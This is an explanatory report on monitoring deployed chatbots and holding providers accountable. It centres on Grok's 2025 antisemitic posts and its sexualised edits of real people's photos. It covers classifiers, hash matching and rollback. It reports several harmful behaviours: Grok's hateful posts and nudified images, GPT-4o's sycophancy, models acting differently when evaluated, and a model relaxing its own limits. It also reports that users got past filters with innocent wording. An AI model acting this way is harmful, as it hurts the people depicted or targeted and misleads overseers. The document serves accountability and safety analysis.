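# Monitoring Deployed Chatbots and Holding Their Providers Responsible for Harmful Outputs

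## What does monitoring a released chatbot involve, and who counts as its provider?

A chatbot is a program that answers requests in ordinary language, and many current ones also make and edit pictures. Monitoring a released chatbot means measuring what it produces once the public is using it, and acting on the results. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the American standards institute NIST, draws on the views of about 200 outside experts and of staff from more than ten US federal agencies. It reports that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring are still at an early stage.

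Much of the evidence on how such monitoring fails comes from one chatbot, Grok, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXSI) released in November 2023. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on the social network X. Around New Year 2026, it turned photographs of real people, some of them children, into sexual images, many of which appeared on X. Who should have caught these outputs depends on which of the several things called Grok produced them and which company was running it.

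### Model, product and platform

Every chatbot runs on a model, which is a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that a computer uses to turn a request into text or a picture. A model by itself has no users or terms of use. The provider turns it into a product by adding an interface, a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's request) and safeguards, including classifiers, which are models that score requests or outputs for prohibited content. A platform is a service on which users, or the chatbot itself, publish to other people.

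These parts can change separately. When Grok first offered pictures, in August 2024, the image model belonged to another company. xAI brought in its own model, Aurora, that December, and in July 2025 replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which was better at keeping a person's face true to the original photograph. Users saw the name Grok throughout. This history comes from the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), the findings of a privacy investigation into xAI and into X Corp., the company that runs X. The findings separate three forms of Grok:

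| Form | Who runs it | Who can see a reply by default |
|---|---|---|
| Standalone app and website | xAI | The user, plus anyone to whom the user gives a link |
| "Grok on X", a tool inside X | X Corp. | The user, plus anyone to whom the user gives a link |
| The @Grok account on X | xAI | On a public thread, everyone |

Of Grok's three forms, the X account is the unusual one. When a user mentions @Grok in a conversation on X, the answer appears in that conversation under the account's own name. xAI told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that the account is in many ways "like any other user account on X", but it has little in common with other accounts beyond where its posts appear. The three forms also overlap. In December 2025 xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including pictures that other people had posted. The button sent the user to the standalone website, where Grok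 edited the picture, and the user could then post the result back on X.

### Who could answer for one reply

The usual definitions come from the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 3*. A provider is a person or body that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name, whether paid or free. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. A company that builds a model into a product is a "downstream provider" even if the model came from elsewhere, so a company is still a provider if its product uses someone else's image model, as Grok did in 2024.

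Suppose a woman posts a photograph on X, and a man replies by asking @Grok to undress her in it. The Grok account then posts the altered picture in the thread.

The man started the process, and both companies based their defence in Canada on that. They argued that "users bear primary responsibility for the content that they generate", and X Corp. added that any use of personal information was "initiated and determined by the user". If he acted for private reasons, he is not a deployer under the AI Act, so its duties for deployers do not apply to him, though criminal law may.

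xAI is the provider. It developed the system, offers it under its own name, and can change the model, the system prompt or the filters.

The deployer is harder to name. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) assigns these roles across 9,001 recorded AI incidents, and its coding rules treat the platform as the deployer whenever the platform's own AI answers in public. That points to X Corp. But xAI operates the @Grok account, so on a plain reading of the definition, xAI is using the system under its own authority and is the deployer. Both readings are arguable. The companies have had a common owner since March 2025, and SpaceX has been the parent of the whole group since February 2026, so the answer affects which duties each company has more than who ultimately pays.

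X Corp. also runs the platform, and the EU's Digital Services Act places duties on very large platforms regardless of who deployed what under the AI Act. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an inquiry into whether X assessed and reduced the risks of bringing Grok's functions into its service.

The Privacy Commissioner of Canada rejected the companies' argument about users. The user supplies the prompt and often the picture, but the Commissioner found both companies accountable for the result because they collect that material and process it with a tool that they built, host and offer commercially. The decision concerns privacy law and doesn't settle questions such as criminal guilt. But its reasoning shows the weak point in the companies' position, which is the assumption that only one party can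 be responsible. The woman in the example may never have used Grok, and both the man who made the request and xAI, whose system granted it, can be to blame.

### Illegal content and content the provider forbids

Three kinds of output matter here. Antisemitic content expresses hatred or contempt for Jews as Jews, and includes conspiracy theories about them, praise for their murder and Holocaust denial. Sexual content includes explicit text, pictures and conversation, most of which is legal when everyone involved or depicted is a consenting adult. The third and most serious kind is sexual images of people who did not or could not consent to them. Non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) means intimate images of an identifiable person, real or generated, made or shared without that person's consent. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means sexual depictions of children, for which consent is no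 defence. Nudification, the use of AI to make a clothed person in a photograph appear undressed, can produce either NCII or CSAM.

The law treats these differently. CSAM is illegal nearly everywhere, and Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, calls it the content whose "illegality is least in doubt". Many countries' bans cover generated images. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, expressly includes "wholly or partially synthetic material". Its narrow exceptions allow for police work and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), but only where national law gives a defence.

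Holocaust denial is a crime in Germany, Austria and France, but the First Amendment generally protects it in the United States. The same reply by a public account can therefore be illegal in Germany and lawful in the United States.

With NCII, the difficulty is often deciding which images are prohibited. The new EU prohibition covers realistic depictions of exposed intimate parts or of sexually explicit activity. A generated picture of a real woman in a bikini she never wore falls outside that prohibition if it exposes nothing further and shows no sexual act, although other laws may still apply. The provider's own rules can prohibit more. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* forbids "undressing or nudifying real persons" and also any alteration of a real person's likeness that puts them in an intimate or sexual context, which would plainly cover many bikini pictures.

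So a provider checks outputs against both its own rules and the law, and the same picture may break either or both. When Grok published images of minors in minimal clothing, Bloomberg Law's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026) described an apparent breach of the provider's own ban on sexualising children. The French government called sexual content that Grok had made without people's consent "clearly illegal". A provider can relax its own rules but not the law, and breaking only those rules usually leads to nothing worse than a refusal or a suspended account. The law also varies by country. ConductAtlas, which archives companies' terms, records a separate list of prohibited material in xAI's terms for Australia. A provider with a worldwide service must either vary its filters by country or apply the strictest rule to everyone, which blocks speech that is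 lawful where some users live.

### What testing before release cannot show

Providers test models before release. These tests are useful, but one limit is that they can miss rare faults. Suppose a chatbot produces a seriously harmful output once in every 100,000 requests. A test of 10,000 requests would miss the fault about nine times in ten. xAI reported about 1.3 million daily users in Canada in February 2026. If each made one request a day, the same fault would appear there about 13 times a day.

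The arithmetic also holds only if test requests resemble real ones, and they often do not. Rao and colleagues point out that testers work mostly in controlled settings, that the same input can yield different outputs at different times, and that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. Users also try wordings that no tester thought of, and a classifier that looks for explicit vocabulary will miss a request that contains none. According to xAI and X Corp., people who wanted sexual images from @Grok got past the safeguards with seemingly innocent words such as "paint" and "floss".

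The product also changes after release. A provider can rewrite a system prompt in minutes without retraining the model, and the edit may change behaviour that testers approved. Grok's antisemitic posts came days after Musk had announced an improved version, and xAI then reversed some of the changes. New features have a similar effect. The @Grok account gained image generation in March 2025 and image editing about a month later. Grok Imagine followed in July and the "Edit Image" button in December. X Corp. had assessed the privacy risks of Aurora, but the Privacy Commissioner of Canada found that the company did not extend the assessment to Grok Imagine until March 2026, after the scandal. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops complained that vendors release features faster than anyone can arrange to monitor them.

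Perhaps the least obvious change to a chatbot is where its replies appear. xAI made no separate privacy assessment of @Grok because, it said, the account processed no new data and was merely "an alternative means of access" to existing image generation and posting features. That describes the data flow accurately, but the Privacy Commissioner of Canada thought a separate assessment was necessary because everyone with access to the thread receives what the account makes. In the standalone app, an abusive picture goes to the person who asked for it, who must take a further step to spread it. The public account publishes the picture as soon as it generates it, so the friends and employer of the woman depicted may see it before any moderator does. Testing the model alone would miss this difference, because the output is the same in both cases.

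Providers are still responsible for poor work before release. xAI had already considered this kind of harm in its general assessment of Grok, which mentioned photorealistic images for sexual exploitation and rated the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk given the safeguards then in place. The Privacy Commissioner of Canada concluded that stronger safeguards at the outset would likely have prevented the harm.

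### Detect, block, correct, report

Monitoring starts with detection, which requires records. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the task as comparing real outcomes with the earlier risk analysis, using data on where and how people use the model, usage data from the applications built on it, and incident reports. Collecting this data reduces users' privacy, since the logs hold whatever they typed, but without it a provider cannot describe what its own service produces. When the Privacy Commissioner of Canada asked how much harmful material Grok had made, X Corp. could count 126 posts that it had removed after reports from users in Canada, but xAI had no reliable way to give a comparable figure for the standalone product.

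Blocking means stopping an output before anyone receives it, or refusing the request that would lead to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists several points at which a company can step in, from screening what users send to filtering what the system returns, with shutting the system down as a last resort. Timing is critical on a public account because readers can copy a picture within seconds.

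Correction deals with harmful outputs that got through. It includes deleting posts, suspending accounts and repairing the cause with a new filter, a changed system prompt or a rollback to an earlier version of the service. Under the AI Act's definition of post-market monitoring, providers review experience from use to identify any need for immediate corrective or preventive action. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) includes preserving evidence among the capacities that institutions need after release, with good reason, because deletion can destroy the proof of what happened.

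Reporting is the step that providers can most easily leave out. Suspected CSAM has an established reporting route. In its August 2026 policy, as quoted by ConductAtlas, xAI promises to send such material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for these reports. The routes for other harmful outputs are incomplete. The AI Act requires providers of systems it classes as high-risk to report serious incidents to the authorities, not to the public. Allmendinger and colleagues matched 1,901 incidents to the US securities filings of the companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. These filings are written for investors, so the figure may understate what companies tell regulators in private. Even people who want to report a problem may not know where to send it. One participant in the NIST workshops could not tell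 where to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

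## How do providers detect and stop harmful outputs in a running service?

Providers use several safeguards in sequence because each may catch what another misses. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) call this defence in depth in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, and judge that every current technique has flaws on its own. Some safeguards act in the seconds between a request and its answer. Others work over days or months, as the provider looks for harmful outputs that got through, deals with the accounts responsible and repairs the service.

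### From request to answer

If the man in the earlier example instead uses a private app to ask a chatbot to undress a woman in a photograph, two safeguards are in place before he types anything. In refusal training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests. The system prompt can also restate the rules for a particular product.

Anthropic has measured the effects of refusal training and the system prompt in its chatbot, Claude. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the report on tests and safeguards published with the model, covers harmful requests in seven languages and 16 policy areas. With refusal training alone, 94.67% of replies gave no help with the harm. Adding the public Claude app's system prompt raised this to 99.53%. In longer conversations about child safety, where a simulated user pushed gradually towards a harmful answer, the model behaved properly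 throughout in 84% of cases without the prompt and in all cases with it. The prompt also raised refusals of harmless requests from zero to 0.34%. Claude produces only text, so these results do not apply to pictures.

In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 showed weaknesses in handling self-harm and child safety, and Anthropic addressed them largely by changing the prompt. But a prompt only protects products that include it, so outside developers who build on the bare model have to write their own, as Anthropic advises. In both cases, the model judging a request is also the one the user is trying to persuade. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation.

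Providers can use classifiers that are separate from the chatbot to check for harmful content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, describes how they handle a picture request. A language model checks the request against OpenAI's policies, and a separate safety model then examines the text and any uploaded picture. The system considers the two together because a holiday photograph and an instruction about clothing can each be harmless even if the edit they describe is harmful. If either check finds a violation, the service doesn't make the picture.

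Input checks cannot catch every sexual image, because an innocent request sometimes produces one. Classifiers may recognise that a photograph shows an adult woman, but they cannot detect whether she agreed to the edit. A provider that wants to stop non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) therefore has to refuse sexual edits of all real people, including the few who would have agreed to them.

If the request passes, the model generates the picture and can still avoid harmful content while doing so. OpenAI trained the "thinking" mode of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which reasons before it generates an image, to turn a harmful request into an acceptable picture.

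An output classifier then inspects the result before the user sees it. This is the only check that can catch a harmful picture nobody asked for. For video, OpenAI runs the frames and a transcript of the audio through similar models. For text, a classifier can read the reply as the model writes it and stop it partway. The Anthropic paper *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that a classifier was harder to defeat when it read the reply together with the request.

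Context matters especially for antisemitic text, since a historian may quote the same sentence that a neo-Nazi endorses. Automated graders can also miss the difference between reproducing hateful text and endorsing it. GPT-5.5 scored low on a test for hateful content, and OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate hateful text, which its rules allow.

Providers can check an image before showing it, but users expect text to appear at once. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to choose what a slower reasoning model will assess, and in some cases the slower model finishes after the user has received the answer. The provider can still end a private conversation or restrict the account, but a late assessment is of little use on a public account such as @Grok, where replies are visible as soon as they are posted.

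OpenAI also attaches a record of origin to each picture and embeds SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. These marks help investigators trace a picture but don't prevent it from being generated. Bengio and colleagues note that fairly simple processing can remove or damage such marks.

Finally, the service keeps a log. A useful log includes the request, the output, the classifiers' scores and the versions of the model and system prompt in use. Without the versions, engineers cannot tell whether a rise in harmful outputs followed a change they made to the model or prompt.

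### How much the layers catch together

Few providers publish separate results for each check. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) does, for prompts that the company wrote to provoke every kind of forbidden picture, including violent ones. An automated grader decided which of the resulting pictures broke the rules, and OpenAI counted how many of these each check would have caught.

| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
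|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the rules | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Recall of the prompt check | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Recall of the image check | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Recall of both together | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures that both missed | 27 | 58 |

In standard mode, both checks missed the same 27 of the 685 prohibited pictures, compared with about 20 expected if their mistakes were independent. In thinking mode, both missed 58, compared with an expected 56. The checks therefore mostly fail on different pictures, which is the argument for running both.

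Recall alone is a poor guide to how safe a service is. The checks had much lower recall in thinking mode, yet in both modes just under 1% of attempts produced a forbidden picture that the checks would have let through. The model made fewer forbidden pictures in thinking mode, but the ones it did make were harder to catch.

For the main model in ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reports that 1.09% of such provoking prompts led to an unsafe picture reaching the user. The rate was 0.52% for sexual content and 0.36% for hate, but the system reached these similar rates in different ways. The safeguards blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts, and another 10.4% ended in a harmless picture. They blocked only 11.9% of the hate prompts, while 87.7% ended in a harmless picture. If this blocking failed, users would probably receive many more sexual pictures than hateful ones.

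These percentages cannot be compared between companies, or even between two of OpenAI's own reports. The share that ChatGPT Images 2.0 let through rose from 0.9% in April to 1.64% in September because OpenAI had changed the test. By late November, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed a card for a newer version, Images 2.6.

The percentages also can't be applied to ordinary traffic, because most people are not trying to provoke a violation. But The Next Web cites OpenAI's figure of more than 3 billion images a week, and if even one in a million were a forbidden picture that the safeguards missed, that would be more than 3,000 a week.

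### Why most flags can be wrong

Prohibited requests are a small share of traffic, so most of the alarms that even a good classifier raises are false. If a service receives one million requests a day and 1 in 1,000 is prohibited, a classifier that catches 95% of prohibited requests (its recall) and wrongly flags 1% of permitted ones (its false positive rate) will correctly flag 950 requests a day and wrongly flag 9,990.

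Suppose a service receives one million requests a day, of which 1,000 are prohibited. Its classifier catches 950 of these and misses 50. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,000 permitted requests, or 9,990. Only 8.7% of the 10,940 flags are therefore correct. If staff spent one minute on each flag, they would need about 182 hours a day, or 23 people working eight-hour shifts.

Suppose a stricter check then examines only the flagged requests. It also has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the quick check. It confirms about 902 of the 950 correct flags and only about 100 of the 9,990 wrong ones, so 90% of the blocks are now right. But it also releases about 48 prohibited requests that the quick check had caught, which raises the number that pass from 50 to about 98.

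The provider can recover some of that loss by lowering the quick check's threshold for flagging requests, since a flagged request is no longer refused automatically. If the check's recall rises to 99% and its false positive rate to 10%, it sends about 101,000 requests a day to the strict check.

| Arrangement | Permitted requests blocked | Prohibited requests that pass | Share of blocks that are right |
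|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 9,990 | 50 | 8.7% |
| Quick check, then strict check | about 100 | about 98 | 90% |
| More suspicious quick check, then strict check | about 999 | about 60 | 48% |

Results in practice are likely to be worse than this, because a permitted request that the quick check wrongly flagged is often hard for the strict check too. If the strict check in the second arrangement wrongly confirmed 10% of the false alarms instead of 1%, fewer than half of its blocks would be correct.

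Anthropic uses this design against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one version that Cunningham and colleagues tested, a classifier that needs little compute read all traffic and passed about 10% of it to one that needs more. A later version, whose quick check uses signals from inside the model, flagged 0.05% of live traffic, compared with 0.38% for the system Anthropic had described a year earlier. These figures can't be assumed to apply to sexual or hateful content, which is more common and less clearly defined.

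The right balance also depends on what the provider does after a flag. A wrong refusal annoys a user, while a wrong report to the police can harm an innocent person. A provider can therefore block outputs on weak evidence but require a person to confirm the flag before it reports anyone.

### Why hash matching misses new images

Hash matching is a far more precise way for providers to detect child abuse images that investigators already know about. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file to identify it. The service computes the hash of each uploaded picture and checks it against a list of hashes of known images. Some methods, including Meta's PDQ, give similar hashes to pictures that look alike, so a resized copy still matches.

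The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) maintains the main American hash list. According to its *2025 CyberTipline Report*, analysts review a picture or video at least three times before adding its hash. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies, all of which had joined voluntarily.

Hash matching can stop a user from uploading a known abuse image for a chatbot to edit. It cannot recognise a new image that the chatbot makes from an ordinary school photograph, because no analyst has seen that image and added it to a list. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for outside developers, mentions an NCMEC list for AI-generated CSAM. Such a list helps catch later copies once somebody has found and reported the original.

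New images need a classifier that judges what a picture shows, and such classifiers make errors. The same guide recommends classifiers from Thorn, an organisation that builds child-safety tools, and Google's Content Safety API, which ranks pictures by how urgently a person should review them. In its own products, OpenAI combines hash matching, Thorn's classifier for uploads and its own models.

Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports in the first half of 2026, of which 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from a classifier for previously unknown material (Anthropic, 2026). Because Claude produces only text, these reports mainly concern material that users uploaded. A service that generates images would have to rely much more on the classifier.

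### What the provider finds later

The methods described so far rely on classifiers to detect harm, so providers also need to look for what their classifiers missed. Random sampling is unbiased but inefficient. In the service described above, the quick check misses about 50 prohibited requests a day. If a reviewer read 10,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests each day, they would find an average of 0.5 missed requests, and on about 60% of days they would find none. Sampling requests that scored just below the threshold is more productive, but it won't find harms to which the classifier gives a low score.

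Samples also expose private conversations to staff. Privacy-preserving analysis reduces this exposure by removing names and account details, having a model label each conversation, and showing staff only totals. OpenAI applies part of this method before releasing a new model such as GPT-5.5, using traffic stripped of identifying details to estimate how often the model would produce disallowed content. Totals can show that a type of harm is growing, but they cannot identify the account responsible and may hide rare harms.

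Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists user reports and proactive detection as its two methods. User reports work best where other people can see the output. In a private chat, a man who asks for a nudified picture of a woman has no reason to report it, and she can do so only after it has reached her or someone she knows.

A provider that identifies misuse can act against the account. Anthropic says its responses to sexual harm to children range from warnings and changes to a user's prompt to permanent bans. It banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million it banned in the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries that Anthropic does not serve, so they can't be used to count the users who sought sexual or hateful material.

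About 398,000 banned users appealed, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 of those bans, or roughly one in nine. The share of mistaken bans is unknown, because most people who lost an account did not appeal. A ban also does not retrieve a picture the user has already saved.

American law requires companies to report suspected CSAM to NCMEC once they become aware of it, and NCMEC passes the reports to the police. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, over eight times Anthropic's number. These counts don't show how dangerous ChatGPT is relative to Claude, because ChatGPT makes pictures and Claude does not, the two services differ in size, and OpenAI may file several reports about one user or one file. A rising count can also mean that a company has improved its detection or changed its criteria, as WIRED explained in *OpenAI’s child exploitation reports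 increased sharply this year* (2025). Google also publishes its number of reports, but not how many concern AI.

NCMEC's total is also easy to misread. It received 1.5 million reports connected with generative AI in 2025, but more than 1.1 million came from Amazon, which had found suspected CSAM in material collected for training models. Those reports contained nothing that could lead the police to an offender or a victim. Of the remainder, more than 182,000 involved people who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it.

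A report is useful only if the police can act on it. In 2025, NCMEC could not work out where the offence had happened in more than half of the reports from each of 12 companies, including xAI. NCMEC saw significant improvement from xAI in early 2026. Mistaken reports also waste investigators' time on false leads, as The Washington Times (2026) pointed out in its coverage of NCMEC's findings.

### Staged release and rollback

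A provider can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to a few people first. Anthropic typically starts with its own employees, then adds selected customers and gradually widens access. This works only if somebody measures the right thing at each stage, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

That month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the probable cause was a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model for answers that users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

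The update scored well on prepared questions, and users seemed to like it in an A/B test, which compares two versions on small groups of real users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update based on the scores and A/B results.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly, and on Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours.

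The testing failure that missed sycophancy also applies to antisemitic and sexually abusive outputs, because user approval is a bad measure when the harm falls on someone else. For example, a man who wanted a sexual picture of a colleague will rate it well. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and committed to treating bad behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even when user ratings are good. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers.

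The rollback was fast by the standards of most software, but the faulty version was still in general use for about three days. A rollback also helps only if an earlier version is safe. If the fault lies in a new feature, such as image editing on a public account, the provider may have to switch the feature off.

### Over-blocking, privacy and models that nobody watches

The people most likely to be blocked by an overcautious filter often have good reasons to raise a sensitive subject, such as Holocaust historians, doctors and survivors of abuse. Anthropic admits that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5.1 will block some harmless requests about computer security, because it chose a wide safety margin while it improves them. Defenders of strict filters can point to the second check, which removes most wrong blocks, and to appeals.

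Those replies are stronger for pictures than for text. Wrongly blocking an edit to a real woman's photograph deprives the user of a picture, while wrongly allowing one harms a person who never used the service. A strict filter on antisemitic text can also block work that explains and opposes antisemitism, so a single threshold for pictures and text would be a poor choice.

Governments can also demand the logs that monitoring requires. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations, 620 for other account data, and 28 emergency requests. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad tracking of how people use AI could become surveillance of legitimate activity.

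Analysis without names can measure how common a harm is, but a provider cannot use it to suspend an account or report an offender. A reasonable compromise is to analyse ordinary traffic only in aggregate and keep identifiable records of flagged cases for a short time. False positives then affect privacy too, because with the quick check alone, 9,990 permitted requests a day would go into the identifiable file.

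All these safeguards depend on the provider running the service. If a model is open-weight, its developer has published the numbers that make it work, so anyone can download it and run it on a private computer with no classifier or log, and no account for the provider to suspend. According to Bengio and colleagues, modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated CSAM.

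Strict filters on ChatGPT or Grok will certainly send some offenders elsewhere, but they are still useful because setting up a private model takes effort and some skill. A chatbot inside a social network offers the same ability to millions of people who would never make that effort, and it may publish the result for them. A company that builds an open-weight model into its own app can also run every check described here.

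For private copies, the developer has to act before release. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that removing harmful material from the training data resists later modification better than other methods, although it may work less well for simple abilities, such as writing offensive text, than for complex ones. After release, the platforms where the pictures appear have to detect them, and they too have no hash to match against a new picture.

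## Why did Grok publish antisemitic posts in 2025?

In July 2025, Grok's public account on X praised Hitler and attacked people with Jewish surnames. The most likely cause is that xAI changed the instructions it sent to the model with each request and had no effective check on the replies before they appeared. It is less certain which instructions caused the posts and how much the model itself contributed. xAI had already blamed an altered prompt for a failure in May and promised remedies, but Grok posted Holocaust denial in November.

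### Sixteen hours in July

xAI apologised late on Friday 11 July, as Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* reported, and explained what it thought had gone wrong. The Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces the technical explanation. The timeline below combines it with WIRED's *Grok Is Spewing Antisemitic Garbage on X* (2025) and Peters's *Grok stops posting text after flood of antisemitism and Hitler praise*, an article in The Verge. All times are Pacific.

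| When | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 4 July | Musk announces that xAI has "significantly" improved Grok |
| Sunday 6 July | xAI changes its published system prompt; Grok tells a user that "Jewish executives" put subversive themes into Hollywood films |
| Monday 7 July, about 11 pm | An update revives a set of old instructions |
| Tuesday 8 July, morning | xAI notices bad replies and starts to investigate |
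| Tuesday, about 3:13 pm | xAI disables the bot on X |
| Tuesday, by 5:15 pm | The Grok account announces that xAI is removing posts |
| Tuesday, by 6:50 pm | xAI has deleted one line from the published prompt |
| Friday 11 July, late evening | xAI apologises |

The worst posts followed a request on Tuesday to identify a woman in a TikTok screenshot. Grok gave her a name with the surname Steinberg and accused her of celebrating the deaths of white children in recent floods in Texas. The screenshot appears to have been unrelated to the floods, according to WIRED, although a since-deleted account with that name seems to have posted such comments. Grok then wrote that people with surnames like Steinberg often appeared in radical left-wing activism, and used the phrase "every damn time", which neo-Nazis have long used to harass Jews online. It named Hitler as the man to deal with "anti-white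 hate", and by evening on the US East Coast it was repeatedly calling itself "MechaHitler", after a video game villain.

Grok's posts had other targets besides Jews. Semafor's *Elon Musk’s xAI deletes antisemitic Grok posts* (2025) reported that Grok threatened the president of Turkey, where a court ordered a block. *No Grok No*, a commentary from the next day, includes one user's complaint that Grok was publishing violent rape fantasies about members of the public.

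xAI began deleting posts on Tuesday after complaints from X users and the Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, according to Reuters' *Musk’s AI firm deletes posts praising Hitler from Grok chatbot* (2025). The account did not stop posting altogether. Peters and PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025) both describe it answering users with pictures and no text.

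xAI said it stopped the bot because of "increased abusive usage", which puts part of the blame on users. But even if its staff noticed the bad replies only just before noon, they left the bot running for more than three hours afterwards. They did not need to know the cause to switch it off.

### Does xAI's explanation account for the posts?

When someone mentions @Grok, software outside the model collects the post and its thread, adds xAI's instructions and sends everything to the model. xAI says the fault was in this software, where Monday night's update reactivated old code that added discarded instructions to the requests. It says it then ran ablations, removing parts of the system to see which caused the fault, and traced the problem to three instructions. One told Grok to "tell it like it is" and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand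 a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging.

When Grok copies the tone of a neo-Nazi's post, it continues the hateful rhetoric, though copying the tone of a polite question is harmless. Grok's replies also become part of the thread, so one hateful reply makes another more likely. *No Grok No* describes a similar feedback loop, in which a model that has produced extremist text predicts what an extremist would write next.

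Grok's behavior changed suddenly, which supports xAI's explanation. eWeek noted that Grok had earlier called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic. xAI said that none of its other services were affected, and *No Grok No* reports that the private version of Grok stayed normal. If the public and private versions used the same model, the cause was probably outside the model.

The public account and the private version may not have used the same model. Read's *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* discusses a theory that xAI had quietly put Grok 4 on the public account before its official launch on 9 July. The evidence is weak. The account had answered one question as though it were Musk, and Grok 4 turned out to search for Musk's opinions before answering some questions. xAI's explanation contradicts the theory, but the private version's normal behaviour is consistent with it, because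 that version could still have been running the older model.

The reply about "Jewish executives" is harder for xAI to explain, because Grok posted it on Sunday, the day before the update. The prompt that xAI had just changed is a likely cause. It told Grok to assume that opinions from the media were biased and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. *No Grok No* records that Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, also noticed a larger change around the same time, which had removed warnings to be cautious about X posts and search results. Grok needed those warnings because it draws on users' posts for its answers.

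Mirroring doesn't obviously explain the Steinberg posts either. According to WIRED, the user asked who a woman was, and Grok supplied the surname and the accusation. Screenshots can mislead, though, because users can hide instructions in a post.

Some experts doubted that a prompt alone could have caused the posts. Solomon Messing, a New York University researcher who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a change in training was a more likely cause. *14 posts tagged “grok”*, by the programmer Simon Willison, quotes Ian Bicking's objection that small prompt changes do not make other companies' models produce Nazi content. Both were discussing the published "politically incorrect" line, before xAI blamed the three other lines. Those three are hardly more extreme, so the objection still applies.

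xAI said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model", but on 12 July Musk wrote that he had spent hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt and that too much "garbage" was coming from the foundation model. Maginative's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes for Grok’s antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* reproduces his post. Musk and xAI may both be right, since the revived instructions could have set off Tuesday's posts and a better-trained model might not have followed them. xAI's ablations might show how much each contributed, but its statement gives no figures from them.

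Checking Grok's replies before they were posted could have stopped many of the antisemitic posts, whatever caused them. On Tuesday the Grok account announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which implies that it had no effective filter until then. Messing said he would have run a hate-speech detector.

Such a detector can raise an alarm even if it catches only a modest share of hateful replies. Suppose the account posts 10,000 replies an hour and the detector wrongly flags 1% of the acceptable ones. If hateful replies rise from 2 an hour to 200 and the detector catches half of them, hourly flags rise from about 101 to 198. Most of the flags are wrong at first and about half are later, but nobody has to read the flagged replies to see that the total has nearly doubled.

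### How Grok's failure differed from Tay's

In 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter. A post on the forum 4chan urged people to flood it with abusive language. Within 24 hours, users baited Tay into racist and antisemitic statements, including praise for Hitler, and Microsoft took it down (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Tay had tweeted more than 95,000 times by then.

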